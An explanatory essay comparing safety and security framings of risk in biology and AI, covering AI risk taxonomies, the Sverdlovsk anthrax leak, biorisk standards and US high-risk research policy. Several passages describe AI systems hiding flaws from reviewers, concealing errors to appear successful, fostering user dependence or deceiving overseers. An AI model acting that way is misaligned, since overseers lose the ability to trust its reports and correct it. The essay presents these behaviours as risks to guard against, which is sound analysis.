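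Misaligned objectives therefore go under safety, and so does the possibility that a very capable system with the wrong aims could threaten human survival, because that could happen without a human attacker. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, has adopted these definitions. Lin, Sun and Shroff also use "misuse" for cases where nobody means any harm, such as a patient who relies on a chatbot's false medical advice. They count that case as a safety problem.

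Google DeepMind's division, in the paper by Shah and colleagues, is also based on who has bad intent, but it includes the possibility that the AI system does. The difficult boundary is between misalignment and mistakes. The paper draws it by whether the harm comes from the system and its training or from circumstances the system couldn't have known about. For example, if an AI system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody had told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake. If the system had learned during training to say whatever made users dependent on it, the resulting harm would be misalignment.

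This boundary is useful because developers can look for misalignment by examining the model itself, but to find mistakes or misuse they also have to look at where and how people use it. That seems a better reason for a separate misalignment category than the claim that the AI is an adversary. However, the category is very broad. It includes both a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups because of a learned bias and one that deliberately deceives its overseers.

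The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, such as scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons; malfunctions; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. It classes loss of control, including through misalignment, as a malfunction. But its chapter on loss of control also describes people who might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they think the system deserves to be free of restrictions. The report therefore doesn't divide risks strictly by intent.

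The table applies each scheme to the same three cases. In the first, the medical system has only the digital records, but the doctors passed on the key fact by word of mouth. In the third, the developers rewarded a coding system for getting its changes approved, and it learned to seek approval instead of writing good code.

| Case | *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
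|---|---|---|---|
| A medical system gives bad advice because it lacks a key fact | Safety | Mistake | Malfunction (reliability) |
| A criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious code | Security | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A coding system hides flaws from its human reviewers | Safety | Misalignment | Malfunction (loss of control) |

All three schemes separate the criminal from the medical error. Two group the coding system with the medical error, and the third gives it its own category. Anyone who wants to divide AI risks by intent therefore has to decide whose intent counts. If only human intentions count, misalignment is a kind of accident, and it goes to people who are good at testing. If the system's own aims also count, misalignment becomes a job for security staff as well. A third answer avoids the question of intent by treating misalignment as a hazard that adapts to the measures against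 it.

The schemes also differ over harms that build up across a whole society. Lin, Sun and Shroff have no separate category for these harms. Nobody intends them, so a simple division by intent would group widespread job losses with software bugs. Better testing won't prevent job losses, though, and might even speed them up by making the software more useful.

### Sverdlovsk and the unlocked freezer

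In the spring of 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military facility there. The Soviet government kept foreign investigators out. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, it was unclear for years how many people had died and whether any release had been accidental or deliberate.

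Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, led investigations in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, according to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with his colleagues, reports that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the facility to the southern edge of the city, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The investigators concluded that airborne anthrax escaping from the facility had caused the outbreak.

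The immediate cause was an ordinary maintenance mistake. Staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

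*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists the Sverdlovsk anthrax release as accidental and attributes it to a miscommunication about a filter. That classification is clearly right if the test is whether anyone meant to release the spores. But this biosafety failure happened at a facility whose whole purpose was the deliberate misuse of biology. It was preparing anthrax for use in missiles, four years after the Biological Weapons Convention had banned such work. A new filter would probably have saved the victims but left the weapons programme running, whereas shutting the programme down would have protected both the city and the people the missiles were meant for.

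Sverdlovsk also supports the separators' argument about information. The Soviet military didn't tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. Officials applied the secrecy of a weapons programme to an accident when doctors urgently needed the facts. This is an extreme case and doesn't show that security at an ordinary laboratory has the same effect.

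Negligence that enables a theft is less dramatic and probably more common. For example, a supervisor might leave a freezer unlocked over the weekend, allowing somebody to steal a tube. The thief may have intended serious harm, even though the supervisor intended none. NTI's definition covers this case because it concerns practices that protect against deliberate misuse, and locking the freezer is one of them, whatever the reason somebody failed to do it. The relevant intent is that of the person the lock is meant to stop. Blame still has to be assessed separately for each person, so the thief might face prosecution and the supervisor a reprimand.

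*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells its AI agent that any refund over $50 requires approval. A dishonest customer might trick the agent into breaking the rule, or the agent might break it by mistake. The rule and the loss could be the same in both cases, and whether the company calls it a safety rule or a security rule depends on which source of risk it has in mind. A fixed check in the software that blocks every unapproved refund over $50 would deal with both. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) handles such overlaps differently, using "safety" for preventing unacceptable harm of either kind and reserving "security" for protecting the system against attack.

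Supporters of the separation reply that a category can guide work without sorting every event. Shah and colleagues group risks that need similar remedies, and they say that their four areas are "not a categorization". Hospitals likewise keep separate departments for bones and lungs, even though some patients have both a broken rib and pneumonia. At Sverdlovsk, an engineer could have insisted on the filter and an arms inspector on closing the plant without agreeing on how to classify the outbreak.

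This reply works well for expertise but is less convincing for incident reports, because somebody has to send each report to an office, and a mixed case may not reach the office that needs it. A biosafety officer who finds the freezer unlocked may think it is a matter for security, and the security officer may never hear about it. Separate offices would have to copy each other in on such cases. Lin, Sun and Shroff draw the line as firmly as anyone, but they still want one risk management framework for both fields, with mixed teams and a joint response to incidents. Their disagreement with people who would merge the fields is therefore mostly about how much everyday work to share.

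## The case for managing accidents and deliberate acts together

In many laboratories the biosafety programme also handles security, and WHO considers this the ideal arrangement. Its 2024 guidance calls laboratory biosecurity "inseparable from biosafety" and describes the two as a continuum. Managing them as one system is usually called biorisk management.

A diagram in the guidance arranges safeguards along a spectrum from biosafety to biosecurity. The biosafety end has protective equipment and engineering controls such as ventilated cabinets. The biosecurity end has information security, staff reliability checks, codes of conduct, and analysis of whether a project's benefits justify its risks. The safeguards in between serve both purposes and include risk assessment, inventory control, restricted access, incident reporting, training, transport and waste disposal.

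Some of these measures guard against both accidents and deliberate acts. A locked laboratory door keeps out both thieves and visitors who don't know which bench is contaminated. Sterilising old cultures protects waste collectors and leaves nothing useful for anyone who searches the bins. The overlap is weaker for training. Lessons on washing hands and on noticing a colleague's worrying behaviour may take place on the same afternoon, but they have little else in common. So the diagram probably makes the shared work look larger than it is.

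### What WHO's definitions now cover

WHO extends biosecurity to cover accidental unauthorised access. It also defines an accident broadly, as an unintentional or negligent event whose possible results include theft, misuse and weaponisation. If a thief takes a tube from a freezer that a supervisor forgot to lock, the lapse is an accident and the theft is a biosecurity incident. A laboratory with one reporting system can record both in the same report without first deciding whose intent matters.

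Deliberate acts can also lead to accidents. WHO warns that disinformation campaigns against a laboratory may stress its staff, and that stressed staff make more mistakes. Someone who wanted to harm the laboratory might therefore cause a spill without entering the building. If separate offices handled safety and security, the security staff might know about the campaign while the biosafety officer saw only a series of unexplained spills.

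WHO still accounts for an adversary, defining the likelihood of a biosecurity incident as the possibility that a particular actor will choose a tactic and successfully exploit a weakness. People who favour separation describe thieves in a similar way. One organisation can manage both kinds of risk without calculating them in the same way.

WHO recommends that an institution's biosafety committee review projects for both biosafety and biosecurity risks, and says the biosafety officer may also be the security officer. A national regulator would also oversee the most dangerous work, which WHO calls high-consequence research. Independent evaluations of countries' readiness for health emergencies also treat biosafety and biosecurity as a single technical area, one of 19. But although WHO calls the two "inseparable", it lets institutions manage biosecurity under a separate policy.

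### From a workshop agreement to an international standard

Voluntary standards had combined the two fields well before 2024. In *Worth the risk?*, Morris (2024) traces them to CWA 15793, an agreement that participants from several countries wrote in 2008 through a workshop of the European Committee for Standardization. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) based ISO 35001, published in November 2019, on a 2011 revision of that agreement.

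ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), is a management standard. It mostly sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess risks and check its own work, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the requirements. The standard defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, but its definition of "biorisk" includes harm from accidental release, loss, theft and intentional release. One committee and one adviser deal with all of these. The chapter on daily operations covers physical security and inventory just before good microbiological technique and protective clothing.

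The standard uses a repeating cycle of four steps: plan, do, check, act. ISO uses the same cycle in its standards for quality management and workplace safety. Suppose a hospital laboratory stores 400 tubes of bacteria, and its staff worry that one could go missing unnoticed.

- **Plan.** Staff list the ways this could happen. Somebody might throw a tube away by mistake, put it in the wrong rack or steal it. They set a target of accounting for every tube each month and put one person in charge.
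- **Do.** They label the tubes, record every removal and give freezer keys only to people who need them.
- **Check.** After a month, a colleague who doesn't run the freezer counts 394 tubes. The records explain four of the six missing ones, and a fifth turns up in the wrong rack. Nobody can explain the sixth.
- **Act.** The laboratory investigates the sixth tube as both a possible theft and a possible exposure. It also finds that staff tend to skip the record on busy nights, so it moves the record sheet to the freezer door. The next cycle tests whether that helped.

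A monthly count can reveal that a tube is missing before anyone decides whether that is a safety problem or a security problem. However, counts work better against recurring mistakes than against someone who knows the schedule. A thief can take a tube the day after a count and have about a month before anyone notices.

In January 2026 ISO published a companion document, ISO/TS 7446, *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), to help laboratories put the standard into practice. It adds no new requirements. According to ABSA International, a biosafety association whose members helped to draft it, the guidance explains how to assess risks and choose several layers of controls. For each hazard, a laboratory might first consider whether it could avoid the hazard altogether, and rely on gloves and masks only after considering better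 barriers.

ISO marked the main standard for revision in November 2025, and the working group first met to discuss the new edition on 20 March 2026. ABSA International expects publication by November 2028.

### How many laboratories use it

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of laboratories that follow ISO 35001, and the available accounts suggest that few are certified. *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that an expert who helped set up the standard was unsure whether many laboratories had adopted it. A year later, Morris found no certified containment laboratory in New Zealand and few elsewhere. She points to the cost of meeting the requirements and the commitment needed from senior managers.

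The situation in Europe is much the same. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that several European countries make little use of the standard, and some have no accredited body that can audit a laboratory against it. Governments generally don't require certification for a licence, so a licensed laboratory may see little reason to pay for it.

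Some public bodies have tried to make the standard easier to use. Singapore Standards' *SS ISO 35001:2021+A1:2024* (2024) is an identical national version. CDC's *Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations* (2024) offers American laboratories access to the text. New Hampshire's public health laboratory implemented the standard, and its managers told Lab Matters (2023) that it had brought quality and safety together. Morris says some Australian laboratories follow parts of the standard without seeking a certificate, so the number of certificates understates its influence.

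In *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification*, Danelyan and Tumanyan (2025) describe the whole process at their own workplace, a veterinary laboratory in Yerevan that handles dangerous animal diseases. The laboratory already had a modern building, video surveillance and fingerprint locks on its most sensitive stocks. In 2021 a consultant compared it with 54 requirements in the standard and found that it fully met six, partly met 35 and did not meet 13. Its protective clothing and microbiological technique were satisfactory, but it had never formally assessed its biological risks.

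The laboratory spent a year preparing. Its staff took 40 training courses and produced or completed 11 documents, including a risk assessment method that covered both biosafety and biosecurity. Managers worried about the cost and staff about the extra work, until they realised they were already doing most of what the standard required and mainly needed to organise and document it. Auditors examined the laboratory by video call over three days in 2022 and certified it, and it passed its first annual audit in 2023.

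This shows that a reasonably well-equipped laboratory can, with help, introduce one system for both risks in about a year. Danelyan and Tumanyan acknowledge that foreign funding and training made this easier. They don't compare accidents or security incidents before and after certification, so their account can't show whether the laboratory became safer. An audit can confirm that a laboratory has a sensible procedure for reporting spills, but not that staff will follow it after the auditors leave.

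Bowolaksono and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory*, studied 11 university laboratories in Indonesia and found that none had set up a biorisk management system. Staff took some precautions but had no written procedures for them. According to Morris, the laboratories consistently scored lowest on evaluating their own performance, mainly because most had never carried out an internal audit. Without such evaluation, a laboratory can have rules for both safety and security and not know whether either set works.

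### GovAI's proposal for AI-assisted biology

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has used the overlap between the fields to argue for more work on accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* says that assessments of how AI could contribute to biological harm have focused largely on deliberate misuse. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount and speed of biological research, and to bring in people who could not have done such work before. It expects most of this research to be beneficial, but more experiments by less experienced people could also mean more accidents.

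Concern about misuse is widespread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy, of whom 76% called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern. This fits GovAI's account of where attention has gone, though it doesn't show that the interviewees would have ranked accidents lower.

GovAI lists controls that reduce the risk of both accidents and deliberate misuse. Tracking dangerous materials and limiting who can handle them mainly prevent theft and deliberate release, but they also keep the materials away from untrained people. Safety training, near-miss reporting and physical containment mainly prevent accidents. They also make misuse a little harder, because work that breaks the normal rules becomes easier to notice. For example, if every experiment in a building requires a risk assessment, a colleague can question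 an experiment that doesn't have one.

The overlap matters most for what GovAI calls "grey zone" actors, who work with dangerous materials outside or at the edges of normal biosafety and biosecurity rules, with benign or ambiguous intentions. They include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies without biosafety staff. An amateur who cultures something dangerous in a garage out of curiosity may not interest an office that looks for terrorists, and he has no employer whose biosafety officer would check his work. Dividing responsibility by intent can therefore leave him unsupervised, even though both offices would want to know about the dangerous material. WHO has similar concerns about amateur biology, although it notes that many amateur groups have adopted their own codes of ethics.

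GovAI proposes four priorities:

1. People who want access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities, or to other controlled tools that pose biological risks, should have to show a biosafety certificate or similar assurance.
2. A central registry should collect incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology and classify them in a consistent way.
3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors should consider biosafety standards when deciding whom to support.
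4. Self-driving laboratories, where automated systems run experiments, should have containment standards and rules for when to stop an experiment for review.

The first proposal works only if someone can issue the certificates. Garbuglia and colleagues found that some European countries have no accredited auditors for ISO 35001, so strictly requiring that certificate could exclude careful researchers because of where they work. GovAI would accept other assurances, which helps, but someone would have to decide which ones are good enough. A certificate is also weak evidence of its holder's intentions. A well-run laboratory could employ someone with bad aims, and the certificate might make that person's request look more trustworthy.

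GovAI describes accidents as frequent but usually minor, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. It treats biosafety as the foundation and adds targeted measures against the most catastrophic misuse. This is a more modest version of WHO's position, because biosafety and biosecurity share a foundation but keep some separate work.

### Shared controls for AI systems

AI developers could likewise use the same controls against accidents and deliberate acts. An AI agent with access to a company's customer database might delete records by mistake, a criminal might trick it into copying them, or it might conceal its errors because training had rewarded it for appearing successful. The company can limit what the agent can do without knowing which of these will happen.

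| Control | Accident | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict which records the agent can change | A wrong command does less damage | A criminal who takes over the agent can reach less | An agent with unwanted aims can reach less |
| Log the agent's actions | Staff can find the error | Investigators can trace the attack | Staff can compare what the agent did with what it reported |
| Prepare to stop the agent and restore the data | Customers get their records back | The company can cut off the attacker | The company can stop the agent before it knows the cause |

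The company should still design these controls for the hardest case. A log that the agent can edit may be good enough for finding honest mistakes, but an attacker or a misaligned agent could erase the evidence. A single log can serve all three purposes if it is kept where the agent can't change it. During incident response, restoring the database quickly is the right reaction to a mistake but might destroy evidence of an attack, so staff could save a copy first.

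People have proposed similar combinations in biology. At a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, participants discussed using access controls, secure computing and audits to reinforce biosafety norms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for researchers to assess biosafety and biosecurity risks together before AI-assisted work begins and to review them as it continues.

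Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrowed from laboratories more directly. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. The levels required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Level 1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed limited abilities to act autonomously.

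In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The deployment safeguards made it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security safeguards made it harder to steal the model's weights, partly by requiring a second person to authorise access.

Each part would be much weaker without the other. A filter on Anthropic's own service can't restrain a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model on his own computers, and guarding the weights does little good if the public service will answer any question. Level 3 therefore combined the two protections, but mainly against deliberate acts, namely theft and misuse. Anthropic took the idea of graded containment from biosafety levels, which exist chiefly to prevent accidents, and used it largely for what a laboratory would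 call biosecurity.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and built the new version around risk reports and a safety roadmap. The roadmap still pairs goals for security with goals for safeguards against misuse, and it also covers alignment.

### Whether one half would crowd out the other

A combined system has one budget and one set of managers, so the half that attracts more money or produces better figures could crowd out the other. Biology gives some reason to worry about money. Hadshar thinks, with 65% confidence, that the United States is more likely to make standards mandatory when they concern national security. The select agent rules are binding, whereas most other American standards for biological research are voluntary. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense,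 financially supported even WHO's guidance on laboratory biosecurity. A biosafety officer who also runs security might reasonably spend more time on the part of the job with legal penalties and generous funders.

Safety may instead get priority because its results are easier to measure. Suppose a laboratory has 40 spills a year and has never had a theft. Better equipment could halve the spills, and everyone would see the improvement within a year. Better security might also halve the annual chance of a theft, from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would fall from about 18% to about 10%, but in either case the laboratory would most likely see no theft. A manager who has to show results at every annual review would probably choose the equipment, even if a theft would do far more harm than the spills.

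The same could happen in an AI company. Staff can count the dangerous requests a filter blocks, but not the unwanted aims a model has hidden. If one team has to report progress on both, it may gradually come to work mostly on improving filters.

Supporters can answer that a combined system doesn't need a combined score. A laboratory can keep one committee and one incident system but set separate targets and reserve some money for each field. The Armenian laboratory has a single management system with separate biosafety and biosecurity plans. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends dedicated funding for ISO 35001 and regular outside audits of both fields, which would make it harder for managers to neglect one of them unnoticed.

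Money for one field can also benefit the other, and security funding has paid for safety work that might not otherwise have happened. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's programme in Armenia paid for training in both safety and security. An expert told Hadshar that compliance with biosafety standards is high internationally partly because governments spent heavily on regional and national biosafety associations to keep dangerous organisms from people who might use them as weapons.

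Separate offices wouldn't remove the competition either, because both would usually depend on the same institution for money. They would make the division of the budget easier to see, but a combined system can do that too by publishing what it spends on each field. Knowing whether the spending works is harder. Hadshar found little good evidence on how well biological standards reduce risk, partly because many of them don't require laboratories to report results. So a manager who moves money from one field to the other may never learn whether it was a mistake.

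## The case for classifying work by the harm it could do

Some research worries people even without an accident or a theft. Suppose a biologist follows every safety rule, keeps her freezer locked and publishes her results in a respected journal. If the paper reveals how to make a disease worse, a reader may use it to cause harm. Neither her biosafety officer nor her security officer has anything to report, because nobody was exposed and no tube is missing. Merging their offices wouldn't help if the new office still checked only for accidents and theft.

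Policymakers use the term *dual-use research of concern* for legitimate research whose results or products somebody could readily misuse to do serious harm. People who want to classify work by its possible harm think supervisors should first assess how bad the outcome could be, then ask whether it would come from a mistake, a theft or a reader misusing the paper.

### Mousepox and bird flu

The best-known early case appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Australian researchers had altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, as a way to control mouse plagues. The virus unexpectedly killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, so people wondered whether somebody could produce a human virus that defeats a vaccine.

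Better containment would not have addressed this worry because no virus had escaped, and better locks would not have helped because the researchers chose to publish. A review before the experiment would probably have approved it, because nobody expected the result. Once the researchers had the result, the main decision left was whether to share it.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was larger. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* dates the controversy to that year, when scientists announced that they had made a version that could pass between mammals. Two teams had done such work, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan.

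In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the two papers. The researchers voluntarily stopped their experiments in January 2012 and did not resume for a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and both journals published the papers in full that spring and summer.

Some critics feared that somebody would copy the work, and others that the virus would escape from a laboratory, although estimates of how likely an escape was differed widely. These risks needed different precautions, because cutting details from a paper does nothing to prevent an escape and sealing a laboratory better does nothing to prevent copying. But both groups could agree that the work needed unusually close supervision, because either copying or an escape might lead to a pandemic. The best argument for classifying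 by harm is probably that a government can decide a project is dangerous enough to need special review before anyone has settled which danger is greater.

Anthony Fauci, who then ran the US institute for infectious disease research, defended the flu experiments in 2012. He argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature, and that scientists needed such research to stay ahead of it. Simon Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this kind of research. In *The Fauci factor*, he objects that nobody had formally weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. He also points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which the flu experiments had not helped to predict. This second objection is weaker than he suggests, because research on one disease can be useful even if another arrives first. His objection about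 timing is harder to answer, because the large official assessment came only after the controversy had begun.

### How the United States defined the class

The National Research Council had already tried to define this kind of research in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). People usually call it the Fink report, after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It listed seven "experiments of concern", which were those that would:

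- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless organism harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn an organism or toxin into a weapon.

The first six describe a result that a well-meaning scientist might want or stumble upon, and only the last mentions a hostile purpose. The report recommended that scientists review such experiments themselves, partly through the committees that already checked the biosafety of recombinant DNA work, but it did not propose a ban. It also called for a national advisory board, which the government set up and which later reviewed the H5N1 papers.

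In 2007 the board proposed a general definition under which research was of concern if, on current understanding, people could reasonably anticipate that others might *directly* misapply its results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The word "directly" excluded a lot of research, such as a study of how flu moves through schools, which could help an attacker choose a target, but only after much more work. The definition also required potential misuse, so it left out experiments that were dangerous only because the organism might escape.

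The government issued its first policy for overseeing such research in March 2012, while the H5N1 papers were still awaiting publication. The policy covered federally supported projects that met the definition, involved one of 15 named agents or toxins, and could be expected to have one of seven effects similar to those in the Fink report. The list of agents included dangerous bird flu but not mousepox, so the experiment that had started the debate would not have needed a review. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for finding such projects and managing the risks.

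Concern about accidents produced a separate set of rules. According to Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused some *gain-of-function research* on flu, SARS and MERS in 2014. Such research gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Much of it is harmless, but in policy debates the term means making a pathogen more dangerous. A framework published in 2017 replaced the pause with reviews of work that might enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen". Officials identified such pathogens by their likely properties rather than by name. A pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

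Covid then showed that a disease could do enormous damage without killing a large share of the people who caught it. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), in the *New York Times*, reported that the advisory board's draft proposals would extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Broader proposals followed in January 2023. The policy the government released in May 2024 covered more studies than the old rules but was narrower than those proposals, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

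The 2024 policy combined the two sets of rules, with one category for dual-use research of concern and another for "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains that officials chose the latter term because "gain of function" was vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

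The policy was announced a year in advance and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", suspend projects that might qualify, and replace the policy within 120 days. Two days later NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House missed its deadline, and for more than a year researchers were subject to a ban without a full set of rules for applying it.

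### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 with a single *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The new policy drops the list of 15 agents and may cover any organism or toxin that can cause harm.

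Under the policy, a project is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that the health system can't handle. Neither condition depends on whether the harm would begin with a spill or an attack.

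Wain-Hobson says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink report. They match the seven effects in the 2012 policy even more closely. Officials have worried about much the same results for two decades, but they have changed which organisms the rules cover and how they treat the research. In 2012 a worrying project needed a review and a plan to reduce its risks, whereas now the government refuses to fund it.

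Under the policy, a project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts think it has more than a trivial chance of producing one of the outcomes and the consequences could be serious. The scientist and a committee at her institution then weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A new independent body reviews the plan and should make a recommendation within 90 days. Its members include specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, law enforcement, medicine and ethics. The policy still defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, but a single body considers both when it reviews a project.

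Scientists must also keep watching for unexpected results. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop work at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Under a rule like this, the mousepox team might have had to report its result before deciding whether to publish it.

Two features of the policy don't follow from classifying work by harm. First, it bans funding for any life science research in "countries of concern", or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. A study of harmless soil bacteria in such a country would lose its funding because of who was involved. Second, it exempts research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves one of these countries, institutions or people. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. Yet its definition of serious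 consequences includes harm from information, and a published design might be the kind of information that worried people about mousepox. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for now, officials will only monitor the use of AI in biology.

The new system was not fully working in November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for guidance. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish that guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either 17 November or the middle of January 2027.

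### WHO's high-consequence research

WHO's 2024 guidance adopted a similar class, called high-consequence research. The term covers well-meant research if anything it works with or produces, including knowledge, could seriously harm people, society, the environment, or animals and plants. Because the definition doesn't require anyone to intend harm, a project can qualify without anyone identifying an actual or hypothetical terrorist who might misuse it.

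Classifying work by the harm it could do reverses the usual order of a security assessment, in which a security officer first asks who might want to steal something and whether they could. WHO's risk assessment template includes a decision tree for recognising high-consequence research and materials, and the institution then chooses measures to address the risks it finds. A project can therefore get close attention even if the security officer knows of no one who would want to misuse it.

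Research in this class raises both safety and security concerns because its products can cause harm in several ways. A modified virus might infect a technician, or a thief might steal it. An attacker could follow the published method for making it, and so could a well-meaning laboratory with worse equipment. Every laboratory that repeats a dangerous experiment creates another opportunity for an accident, so publication is also a safety problem, though people usually discuss it as a security problem.

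Classifying work by the harm it could do can determine how much effort a project deserves, but specialists in accidents and in attacks still have to decide which safeguards to use. For example, after deciding that a virus is dangerous enough to need special care, a committee still has to think separately about air filters, staff checks and the wording of the paper.

### Predicting harm before it happens

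The mousepox result surprised the people who produced it. Experts who can't predict an experiment's result will find it even harder to predict what a stranger might do with it years later. The 2007 definition was meant to be fair to scientists, so it covers only misuse they could reasonably anticipate. But a scientist who doesn't think much about misuse will anticipate less of it.

*When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay by Sam Weiss Evans in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives an example from AI. Researchers at a US drug company had spent years building models that predict whether a molecule is toxic. An invitation to a security conference prompted them to consider misuse, a thought they wrote "had never previously struck us", even though they had already worked on neurotoxins and Ebola. They found that their system could generate 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six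 hours.

The 2026 policy relies on the lead scientist to make the first judgement, although she has an obvious reason to decide that her project is harmless. She can lose up to five years of federal funding for a false statement. Each year, the independent body may audit up to 25% of the projects declared harmless. If it chose them at random, a wrongly declared project would have at least a 75% chance of not being audited that year, and even an auditor might miss the danger.

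Supporters can reply that supervisors don't need to predict the exact harm. Supervisors had good reason to watch the H5N1 experiments closely without knowing whether a technician, a thief or a reader of the results would cause the harm. Their first assessment also doesn't have to be fully right, since the rules require scientists to reassess their work as it goes on. Reassessment helps most when an experiment produces a visible surprise, as the mousepox one did, and less when the results look ordinary and their use for harm becomes clear only after another discovery.

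### Fixed lists and vague definitions

A fixed list of organisms goes out of date. In written testimony to the Senate, Wolinetz (2024) observed that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and argued for more flexible oversight. The 2012 list contained neither mousepox nor the SARS virus, even though SARS had escaped from laboratories several times by then. A list also can't include an organism that nobody has discovered or made yet. Rules that describe dangerous outcomes avoid this problem. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) presents the focus on potential consequences as the main change in the new policy.

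But a list has the advantage that a scientist can check it in a minute. She may need weeks to work out whether her project could have "significant negative societal consequences", and her funder may still disagree. When the advisory board proposed broader rules in 2023, Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that a lot of research could fall under them "because it's so vaguely written". She thought the rules might cover the type of research behind the Ebola vaccine.

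Lipsitch has a similar worry about the 2026 policy, although he wanted stricter control. In a report excerpted by SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) is more hostile to the policy, and says its broad categories could make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One ASM officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit the research.

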